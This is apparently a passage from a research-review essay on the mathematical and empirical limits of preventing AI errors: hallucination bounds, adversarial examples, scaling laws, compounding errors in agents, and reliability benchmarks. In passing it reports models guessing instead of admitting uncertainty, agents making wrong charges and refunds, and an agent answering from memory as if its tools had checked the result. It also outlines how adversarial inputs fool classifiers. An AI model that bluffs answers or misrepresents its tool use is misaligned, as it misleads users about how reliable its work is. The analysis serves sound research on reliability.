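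### False statements from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement from a language model. Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then adjust the base model in post-training, often partly to make it hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of base models that holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

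The argument starts from the observation that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| members. Let P(x) be the probability of statement x in the source of the training text, and M(x) the probability that the model produces x. The source contains only valid statements, so P(E) = 0. The model's error rate is M(E), the probability that it produces a statement in E.

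Now set a test of true-or-false questions. Half of the test statements come from P and are valid, and half are drawn evenly from E. The model can serve as a classifier for this test: it counts x as valid if M(x) is greater than 1/|E| and as false otherwise. Let e be its error rate on the test. Then

M(E) ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between P and M in the total probability they give to the statements above the threshold.

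The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Each false statement that the classifier accepts has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model produces it with probability greater than 1/|E|. So the model produces such statements at a rate at least twice their contribution to e.

Let B be the set of all statements at or below the threshold. The valid statements that the classifier rejects contribute P(B)/2 to e. The model gives B a total probability of at least P(B) − δ. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least P(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to false statements. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

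If the classifier gets 10% of the test wrong, the model should produce false statements about 20% of the time, provided that false statements far outnumber valid ones and δ is small. Requiring a small δ excludes some models that never err. A model that always answers "I don't know" has a large δ, because real text rarely consists of that phrase. A model that only repeats its training text has a δ about equal to the share of the source missing from that text, which cancels the bound in exactly the cases where it would otherwise apply.

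Kalai and colleagues give a good reason to expect δ to be small in a base model. Pretraining minimises the average of −log M(x) over the training source. Suppose one multiplied the model's probabilities for all statements above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss with respect to s has size δ. If δ were not zero, a small change in s would reduce the loss, so training that has settled at a minimum should already have made that change. A model whose probabilities match actual frequencies in this way is calibrated. Matching at one threshold is a weak requirement that even a model that produces all statements with equal probability meets.

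The result becomes more concrete for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. A model can do well on birthdays it has read but can only guess at the others, so we need to know how often the others will come up. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the training data alone. If one training example is removed at random, its fact is missing from the remaining examples exactly when it occurred only once. The share of examples whose fact occurs once therefore estimates the chance that the next fact will be new.

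Let sr be this share among N training examples. For questions with one correct answer, at least |E| wrong ones and the option of "I don't know", Kalai and colleagues prove that with probability of at least 99%

M(E) ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data (sr = 20%), so they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. With 364 wrong dates per person and a billion training examples, the bound is about 19%, less δ. With a million examples it drops to under 8%, because the correction for chance is larger. The model need not be wrong about the birthdays that appear once, since it may have memorised them. The bound uses them only to estimate how many birthdays never appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is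 at most about 20% under the same conditions, so for large N the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

The bound is therefore large enough to matter for facts of this kind. It does not apply to facts that follow a pattern. For example, a model that has learned to add can get sums right that were not in its training data.

The result also leaves open the possibility that post-trained models could avoid hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated as a model of text, but that would not matter to its users. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but says accuracy will never reach 100% because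 some questions have no available answer. Both can be true because declining to answer lowers accuracy without producing a falsehood.

The usual way of scoring models rewards guessing over saying "I don't know". If a right answer gets one point and everything else gets none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose one model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and declines the other 20. Another model answers the same 80 correctly, guesses at the remaining 20 and gets 2 right. Developers who select for accuracy alone would pick the second model, because its accuracy is 82% against 80%, even though it gives 18 wrong answers and the first gives none.

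### Whether more text or less calibration would help

Kalai and Vempala published an earlier form of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that under the basic assumptions of that work, the bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually disappears. Kalai and Vempala therefore needed a further assumption to rule out the possibility that a large enough corpus would solve the problem.

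Das and Srivastava do without that assumption by looking at how often a model produces statements absent from its training text, which they call innovation. They suppose that there are at most K facts in total and that, given the training text, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. Each statement in the set U of unseen statements is then a fact with probability at most K/|U|. When false statements vastly outnumber true ones, this probability is tiny, so nearly everything new that the model produces is false. Neither adding training text nor giving up calibration helps unless the model stops producing new statements.

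The theorem depends heavily on the premise of equal likelihood. This is reasonable for birthdays, but for arithmetic it would mean that a model which had read thousands of correct sums had no more reason to expect 412 + 309 = 721 than 412 + 309 = 722. The theorem therefore applies where a model has nothing to generalise from, which excludes most of the tasks for which learning from examples is useful. The framework also defines truth only by the source of the training text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

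### Diagonal arguments

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) reach a broader conclusion with a non-statistical argument. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning that a program can calculate its output for every input in finite time. They say the model hallucinates if, for at least one input, its output differs from that of a "ground truth" function, which gives the one correct output for each input.

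Xu and colleagues use Georg Cantor's diagonal method in their proof. They list all the models of some class, in all their stages of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct output for s₀ as something other than what h₀ produces, for s₁ as something other than what h₁ produces, and so on. Every model in the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. If the correct output for sᵢ is instead defined to differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The proof works for any list that a program can generate, and Xu and colleagues argue that it covers all existing language models, because these all run within a limited number of steps.

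Xu and colleagues construct the ground truth in this proof only to contradict the models, but they also give more natural examples of tasks beyond a model's reach. Listing all strings of length n over two letters takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, so a model that runs in polynomial time cannot do it for large n. Their examples from the satisfiability of logical formulas rely on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP. They conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in real language models. They exempt systems that get information from outside sources, such as a database or a program, because the theorem covers only models that learn from input-output pairs.

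*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* repeats the diagonal argument and concludes from the infinitely many failures that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Suzuki and colleagues show that this does not follow, because an infinite set of inputs can have a very small probability. For example, if input 1 arrives half the time, input 2 a quarter of the time, input 3 an eighth of the time and so on, a model that is wrong on every input from 21 onwards gives a wrong answer less than once in a million uses.

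Suzuki and colleagues also prove that a training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the ground truth, if there is enough correct training data from the same distribution as the questions. Their method simply memorises every question and answer in the data. Very long questions are rare, so one can pick a length that few questions exceed, and with enough data nearly all the shorter questions that people ask will have appeared. The proof requires an impractically large amount of data. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 200 trillion strings of ten characters, and most real questions are much longer.

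Suzuki and colleagues present this method as a tool for the proof and do not insist that anyone use it in practice. They aim to show that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the diagonal argument. They are right about that, but the proof does not guarantee that anyone can collect enough data, so it does not show that prevention will succeed.

The diagonal argument does not apply to the sign classifier, because a camera with a fixed number of pixels can produce only finitely many pictures. In principle, a program could store the right label for each picture in a table. Although the table would be far too large to build in practice, the labels are still computable.

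### Declining to answer as a way out

A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid all wrong answers by saying it every time. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions such a system can still be sure to answer. In mathematics there is a definite limit. Let T be a consistent formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. No program that always stops and gives some response can answer "yes" to every sentence that T proves and "no" to every sentence that T refutes, even if it is free to decline all the others.

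A variant of Gödel's argument shows why. It constructs a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "F does not answer yes to G". If F answers "yes", T can prove this, because the calculation is finite, and so refutes G. F should then have answered "no". If F answers "no" or declines to answer, T can prove that too, and so proves G. F should then have answered "yes".

A model that can decline to answer can therefore avoid wrong answers, but it must leave some questions unanswered. Imamura notes that this limit does not apply to some simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for which an algorithm can settle every question. That algorithm may be slow. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the question. Imamura also stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often deployed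 models hallucinate. For most uses, how well a model can identify its own wrong answers matters more, and this has to be measured by experiment.

### Small changes to an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Some researchers have argued that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples when the inputs have many dimensions. A picture's dimension is the number of values it contains, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions.

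The argument relies on isoperimetric inequalities. The oldest is that, in the plane, a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with a given area. In high dimensions, such inequalities imply that most of the space lies close to a region's boundary, even when the region is as compact as possible.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the version for normally distributed data. Suppose every value in the input is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. The misclassified inputs are as far as possible from the rest when they all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Only the position along the line perpendicular to that boundary then matters, and the outermost 1% at one end of a normal distribution begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. So at least half of all inputs lie within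 2.33 units of a misclassified input. A typical input with 150,528 values is about 388 units long (the square root of 150,528), so a change of 2.33 units is about 0.6% of its length.

If developers cut the error rate on random inputs ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, the distance rises only to 4.75. Someone searching for a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong then has to look at most about twice as far as before. This is the clearest mathematical case in which improving accuracy does little for another property that a system may need. However, it assumes that the classifier makes some errors and that inputs look like random noise. The 2019 work is about pictures with added noise, which suit this kind of calculation better than clean photographs do.

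Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), drop the assumption that inputs are normally distributed. They prove results for inputs on a sphere and in a cube, where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. What they need instead is that the pictures in a class are not too concentrated in one part of the space. Let U be the greatest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube, and suppose the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube. One can then derive from the normal version that the share of the class with no differently labelled point within distance ε is at most

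(U/2) × exp(−πε²).

If the class is spread evenly, U = 1, and at ε = 1.5 this share is about 0.04%. Two random points in the cube are about 158 apart, so a change of about 1% of that distance would be enough for almost every picture.

Photographs are far from evenly spread through the cube, though. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so software can compress pictures without losing information. A typical file at 8 bits per value is about 1.2 million bits. If compression halves that, photographs fill roughly one part in 2⁶⁰²⁰⁰⁰ of the cube, and U is at least about 2⁶⁰²⁰⁰⁰. The bound is then uninformative until ε reaches about 364, which is close to 388, the largest distance between any two points in the cube. On this rough estimate, the theorem leaves open whether photographs must have adversarial examples.

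*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the result with the same condition made explicit. If U stays bounded as the dimension grows, the probability that an input is misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby approaches 1. U would not stay bounded for photographs, because a higher-resolution camera adds pixels that closely resemble their neighbours. The result also depends on how one measures a change to the input. Shafahi and colleagues found it harder to prove that adversarial examples exist in the cube when they limited the largest change to any single pixel, as many experiments do.

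The 2026 work also distinguishes two definitions of an adversarial example. Under the first, it is a nearby input that the classifier labels differently. Even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples in this sense, since its label has to change somewhere between a "30" and an "80". Under the second, the classifier must be wrong about the nearby input. Proofs that use the second definition assume a classifier that already makes some errors and show that those errors are easy to reach, so they cannot establish that errors are unavoidable.

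Later researchers have mostly studied particular kinds of classifiers rather than all possible ones. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) deals with image networks whose weights are random, and mentions earlier proofs for trained networks with two layers. Such results are more informative about actual designs, but they might not apply to a different design. The same paper cites Schmidt and colleagues, who showed that training a classifier to resist adversarial changes to its inputs can require far more examples than training it to be accurate, though not that resistance is impossible.

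## Measurements across models: what greater accuracy costs and what it improves

Developers find out how low a real classifier's error rate can go, and how many more examples each reduction requires, by training the same kind of model on larger and larger sets of examples and recording the error rate each time. The proofs do not establish either number.

### The price of halving the error

The results often lie close to a curve of the form

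E(N) = E∞ + cN^−α,

where N is the number of training examples, c is a constant and α determines how steeply the error falls. The floor E∞ is the error rate that would remain with unlimited data. It contains the irreducible error and anything this type of model cannot represent. More data shrinks only the part above the floor, and halving that part takes 2^(1/α) times as many examples. That is about 7 times as many at α = 0.35 and about 1,000 times at α = 0.1.

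Both values of α are realistic. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reports exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35 for models trained for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Image classification was near the upper end and language modelling near the lower.

Later work on language models gives higher exponents, though researchers still disagree about them. These exponents describe how quickly the model's loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next, falls toward its floor. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated an exponent of 0.28 for data, which means that halving the loss above its floor requires about 12 times as much text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered the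 data points from that paper's plots, refitted the curve and got 0.37, which means between six and seven times as much text. Halving the loss above its floor need not halve the number of wrong answers.

Suppose that α is 0.35, the floor is zero, and a sign classifier trained on the 1,033,947 images that Zhao and colleagues assembled misreads 1% of signs. Halving that rate to 0.5% would take about 7.5 million images. A check that caught half of the model's errors would also reduce the uncaught errors to 0.5%. To reach the target of one misread sign in a million, the developers would need about 270 billion times the original number of images, which nobody could collect.

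This calculation supports the strong reading of the claim by Myllyaho and colleagues, but it covers only one way of improving a model, adding more data of the same kind. A firm that knows its classifier misses half-covered signs can photograph more of those signs. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) showed that choosing training examples well can, in principle, make error fall faster than a power law as data is added. Developers also change the model and the training method, and each change can alter how error falls with more data.

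### Wrong labels in the test

Wrong labels in a test set also limit how low the measured error rate can go. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to pick out suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound, then asked people to check them. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

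Let p be a model's true error rate and r the share of wrong labels. If the two kinds of mistake are independent and rarely coincide on the same wrong answer, the measured error rate is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r) = p + r − pr.

With r = 3.3%, a model that is truly wrong 1% of the time appears to be wrong 4.3% of the time. Halving its true error rate lowers the measured figure only to 3.8%. Developers could conclude from that small gain that accuracy had stopped improving, even though they had removed half of the wrong answers.

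Researchers have since cleaned several benchmarks. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, contained an error. Errors can be much more common in tests of agents, where someone has to specify the correct outcome of a whole task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on simulated airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. It kept only 26 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Agents were much more accurate on these 26 tasks than on the full set. Their confidence also matched their results better, because errors in the answer key had made some agents look overconfident when they were right. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so bad labels explain only some of the agents' apparent defects.

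### Accuracy against someone who alters the input

Accuracy on ordinary pictures can approach 100% while accuracy on deliberately altered pictures stays much lower. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and trained classifiers on altered pictures to make them resist such changes. Their best model classified 74% of pictures correctly under a standard attack that can change every pixel slightly. In the scaling curves they fitted to model size, data size and data quality, accuracy under this attack rose slowly and levelled off at about 90%.

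In a small test, people also scored near 90%. The attack had altered some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted, so the last ten points partly reflect a defect in the test. The gap between 74% and 90% is a real weakness of the models, and Bartoldson and colleagues judged that scaling alone could not practically close it. The result concerns one data set and one kind of attack, but it shows that near-perfect accuracy on unaltered pictures guarantees little about accuracy on altered ones, such as a sign with stickers on it.

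### Many steps in a row

The case for accuracy is better when a system has to get many steps right in succession. Let p now be the probability that an agent gets a step right, given that all earlier steps were right. If p is the same at every step, the probability of completing n steps without a mistake is

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 99.9% the probability is about 0.90.

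Critics of language models have used this formula to argue that long tasks are hopeless. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round. They ask how long a task can be if the agent is to succeed with probability s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

For p close to 1, ln(p) is about −(1 − p), so the length is nearly inversely proportional to the error rate per step, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

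| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% is a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. The illusion in the paper's title is that each gain in accuracy may look smaller than the one before while its practical value stays the same or grows.

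Sinha and colleagues tested the idea with a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest of the seven models in the main experiment were nearly perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a faultless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although both could already do a single step.

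In a second test, the models received many words at once and could reason in writing before answering. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words at which each model still gave the right total at least 80% of the time. This was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the formula held exactly, these lengths would correspond to about one mistake in 9,800 steps for GPT-5, one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps. The conversion is rough because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one by one.

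### Why steps are not independent

The formula assumes that p stays constant, but in the running-total experiment p fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues considered whether the growing length of the conversation lowered accuracy or whether the model's earlier errors in the conversation made further errors more likely. To distinguish between these explanations, they altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

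Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value even when the record contained no mistakes, and it dropped further as the share of mistakes rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record almost perfectly, but mistakes in the record still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning, and think it arises because training teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began. For such a model, pⁿ overestimates the chance of completing n steps without a mistake if p is the accuracy of the first step.

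Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the record also helped models that do not reason first. This is fault tolerance, because it stops an error from spreading without making the model better at arithmetic. Asking the models to check their own answers helped less.

An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes does better than the formula predicts, because a wrong step need not ruin the task. Sinha and colleagues' main measure does not credit such corrections. They acknowledge that success on a running total is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, which offer many possible actions and often several correct plans.

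Steps also differ in importance. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, apply this point to the individual pieces of text, or tokens, that a language model produces. They suppose that only k of the n tokens are key decisions, with error rate e₁, and that the others have a much lower error rate e₂. The probability of a correct text is then about

(1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

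If a model has a 1% chance of error on every token, its chance of producing 1,000 tokens without a mistake is about 1 in 23,000. If only 20 of those tokens are key decisions with a 1% error rate, and each of the others has an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 81%.

How quickly success declines depends on how k grows with the length of the text, n. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share stayed constant, success would still fall exponentially, but about eleven times more slowly. Their gentler curves require k to grow more slowly than n, which they offer as a hypothesis. They say nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They make a good case against a uniform error rate per token, but they do not establish that long outputs are reliable.

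Whole tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time on the easy half of its tasks and 95% of the time on the hard half. Its average accuracy per step is 97.45%, and putting that average into the formula gives 8% success over 100 steps. But the agent would succeed on about 90% of the easy tasks and fewer than 1% of the hard ones, or about 46% overall.

Correlated failures also matter when several agents divide the work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents. If a job needs two agents that each succeed 90% of the time, multiplying gives a success rate of 81%. That is too low if the agents always fail together, because the job would then succeed 90% of the time. If one agent is instead a backup for the other, multiplying their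 failure rates gives 1%, which is too low because both would fail 10% of the time.

### Task lengths at 50%, 80% and 99% success

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people it hires to do tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

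*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth may have been faster since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's earlier plot had shown a doubling every four months, and the new one, with much longer tasks, showed some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. If the simple formula held, each doubling would mean the models' error rate per step had halved.

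The data curves imply that developers could not have achieved so many halvings by adding data alone. The original paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, together with better reasoning and use of tools. Adapting to mistakes is a form of fault tolerance, but developers achieved it by building a better model, which counts as prevention. Some of the apparent success of prevention therefore comes from models that have learned to tolerate their own errors.

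A success rate of 50% is far too low for most unsupervised uses. METR's report on GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, put the length of tasks the model could complete at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. For the earlier model o3, the lengths were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. The task length at 50% success thus grew by about half between the two models, and the length at 80% by a quarter. This is only one comparison, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar over many models.

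If an agent had a constant error rate per step, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time would be 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For GPT-5 the ratio was 5.5, probably because tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent fails some short tasks on every attempt, so running it again would not help with them, and these failures reduce the length at which it succeeds reliably.

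METR gives no figure for 99% success, explaining that this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The two published task lengths for GPT-5 allow a rough extrapolation. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of success fall linearly as the logarithm of task length rises. Extending the line through GPT-5's two points gives 99% success on tasks of about half a minute.

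METR expects the length of tasks that models can complete at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace. If the length at a 99% success rate also doubled every four months, it would grow from half a minute to an eight-hour working day in a little over three years. This trend could be used to argue that accuracy alone will be enough, and no measurements so far contradict it. But the projection goes well beyond the tasks METR has tested, and even at a 99% success rate, one task in a hundred would fail.

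The measured lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the lengths could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another.

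The kind of work matters even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of task length on METR's scale with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from the models' general capability scores, not from direct measurements by METR, and the companies' tasks and methods differ from METR's. Even so, a gap this large makes it unsafe to assume that a benchmark's success rate will hold for ordinary work.

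METR's November tests also included tasks whose answers a program cannot check. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Reliability in fifteen models

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether more accurate agents are also more reliable. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest, such as Claude 3 Haiku, date from early 2024, and the newest, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were released in April and May 2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of the 26 clean τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Further runs tested the agents under altered conditions.

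Rabanser and colleagues computed twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rephrases the request, each relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; the Brier score, which combines both |
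| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations that occur |

The outcome consistency score for a task is (2q − 1)², where q is the share of the task's five runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1 with an accuracy of 60%. An agent with the same accuracy but a 60% chance of success on every task would approach 0.04 over many runs. With only five runs per task, the measure overstates the consistency of erratic agents, because even coin tosses score 0.2 on average.

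Calibration and discrimination both use the confidence that an agent states after finishing a task. When a calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, and an agent that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5. An agent that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports do not help identify the 1% it gets wrong. Of the two measures, only discrimination is relevant to the question Myllyaho and colleagues asked about where the inputs that a model gets wrong lie.

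Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. That score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues excluded safety so that a high average could not hide rare but serious violations.

Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, improved noticeably, including on GAIA and especially in the Claude models. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates a model's successes from its failures, generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA and became worse in some of the newest models. Recent models also broke the rules of the customer-service task less often, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind.

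Consistency of outcome stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but not in the same order. Small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so, possibly because a large model can attempt a task in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues had switched off the random choice of the next piece of text in models that allow it, so the remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding and the load on the provider's servers. Because an agent takes many steps, a tiny difference early on can change its later actions.

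The results come from two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. Accuracy on τ-bench was measured on 26 tasks, so the choice of tasks alone gives it a standard error of up to about ten percentage points. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the violations, and it makes mistakes too. The overall score weights three groups equally, and a different weighting could show more progress. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and add that agents with random choice switched on might be less reliable than their tests indicate. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable, since someone who wants new ideas does not want the same list every time.

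Rabanser and colleagues also answer a more basic objection, that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence every time. They reply that this holds only in the limit of perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

Higher accuracy can greatly improve consistency. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task would score about 0.96 for consistency, so an agent can be highly consistent well before it is perfect. But raising accuracy from 90% to 99% does not in itself improve discrimination, because it does not help identify the failures that remain. Nor is higher accuracy enough for safety, since one deleted database can outweigh many completed tasks. Accuracy is therefore only a partial substitute for reliability.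 It is weakest as a substitute for discrimination, which a fallback needs most because it relies on a warning that a particular answer may be wrong.

### Agents whose tools fail

A more accurate model may still cope badly when something outside it breaks. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tested this with MCP-Injector, a program that injects faults between an agent and its tools. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting the two. To choose realistic faults, the researchers sorted 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source tool projects by what had gone wrong and how long it lasted. In the resulting mix, 71% of the faults produced an error message, 19% changed the tool's output without warning, and 10% delayed the answer or withheld it.

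The experiment had 1,350 runs, covering every combination of 25 tasks, two models, three agent programs and three test conditions, each repeated three times. In one condition the agent connected directly to its tools, in another MCP-Injector passed everything through unchanged, and in the third MCP-Injector introduced faults. A language model scored each completed run from 0 to 10, and unfinished runs got 0.

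With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23, a drop of 60%. Among runs that finished, the drop was still 57%, so poor results in those runs account for nearly all of it. In some runs the agent answered without using the tools properly. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its choice of tools. Its answer was good, but the tool had not checked it, as a user might have assumed.

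The two models were gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37), but the interval is wide enough to include a useful advantage or a serious disadvantage. The larger model finished 91.1% of its runs under faults and the smaller one 95.6%, but about half of that gap was also present without faults. The larger model also had more faults per run, 4.6 against 3.9, and scored higher in the runs it finished. The two models performed almost equally well without faults, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of size than about the effect of accuracy.

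Differences between the agent programs appeared larger. LangChain lost less of its score than the other two programs, but only one of those differences was statistically significant, and only barely. The program that lost the most had also received several times as many faults as the others, because it called its tools more often. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the software around the model matters more than the model's size.

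Rabanser and colleagues also introduced tool faults, but most of their models kept nearly all of their accuracy. Although this looks like the opposite result, the two experiments differ so much that both results can be right.

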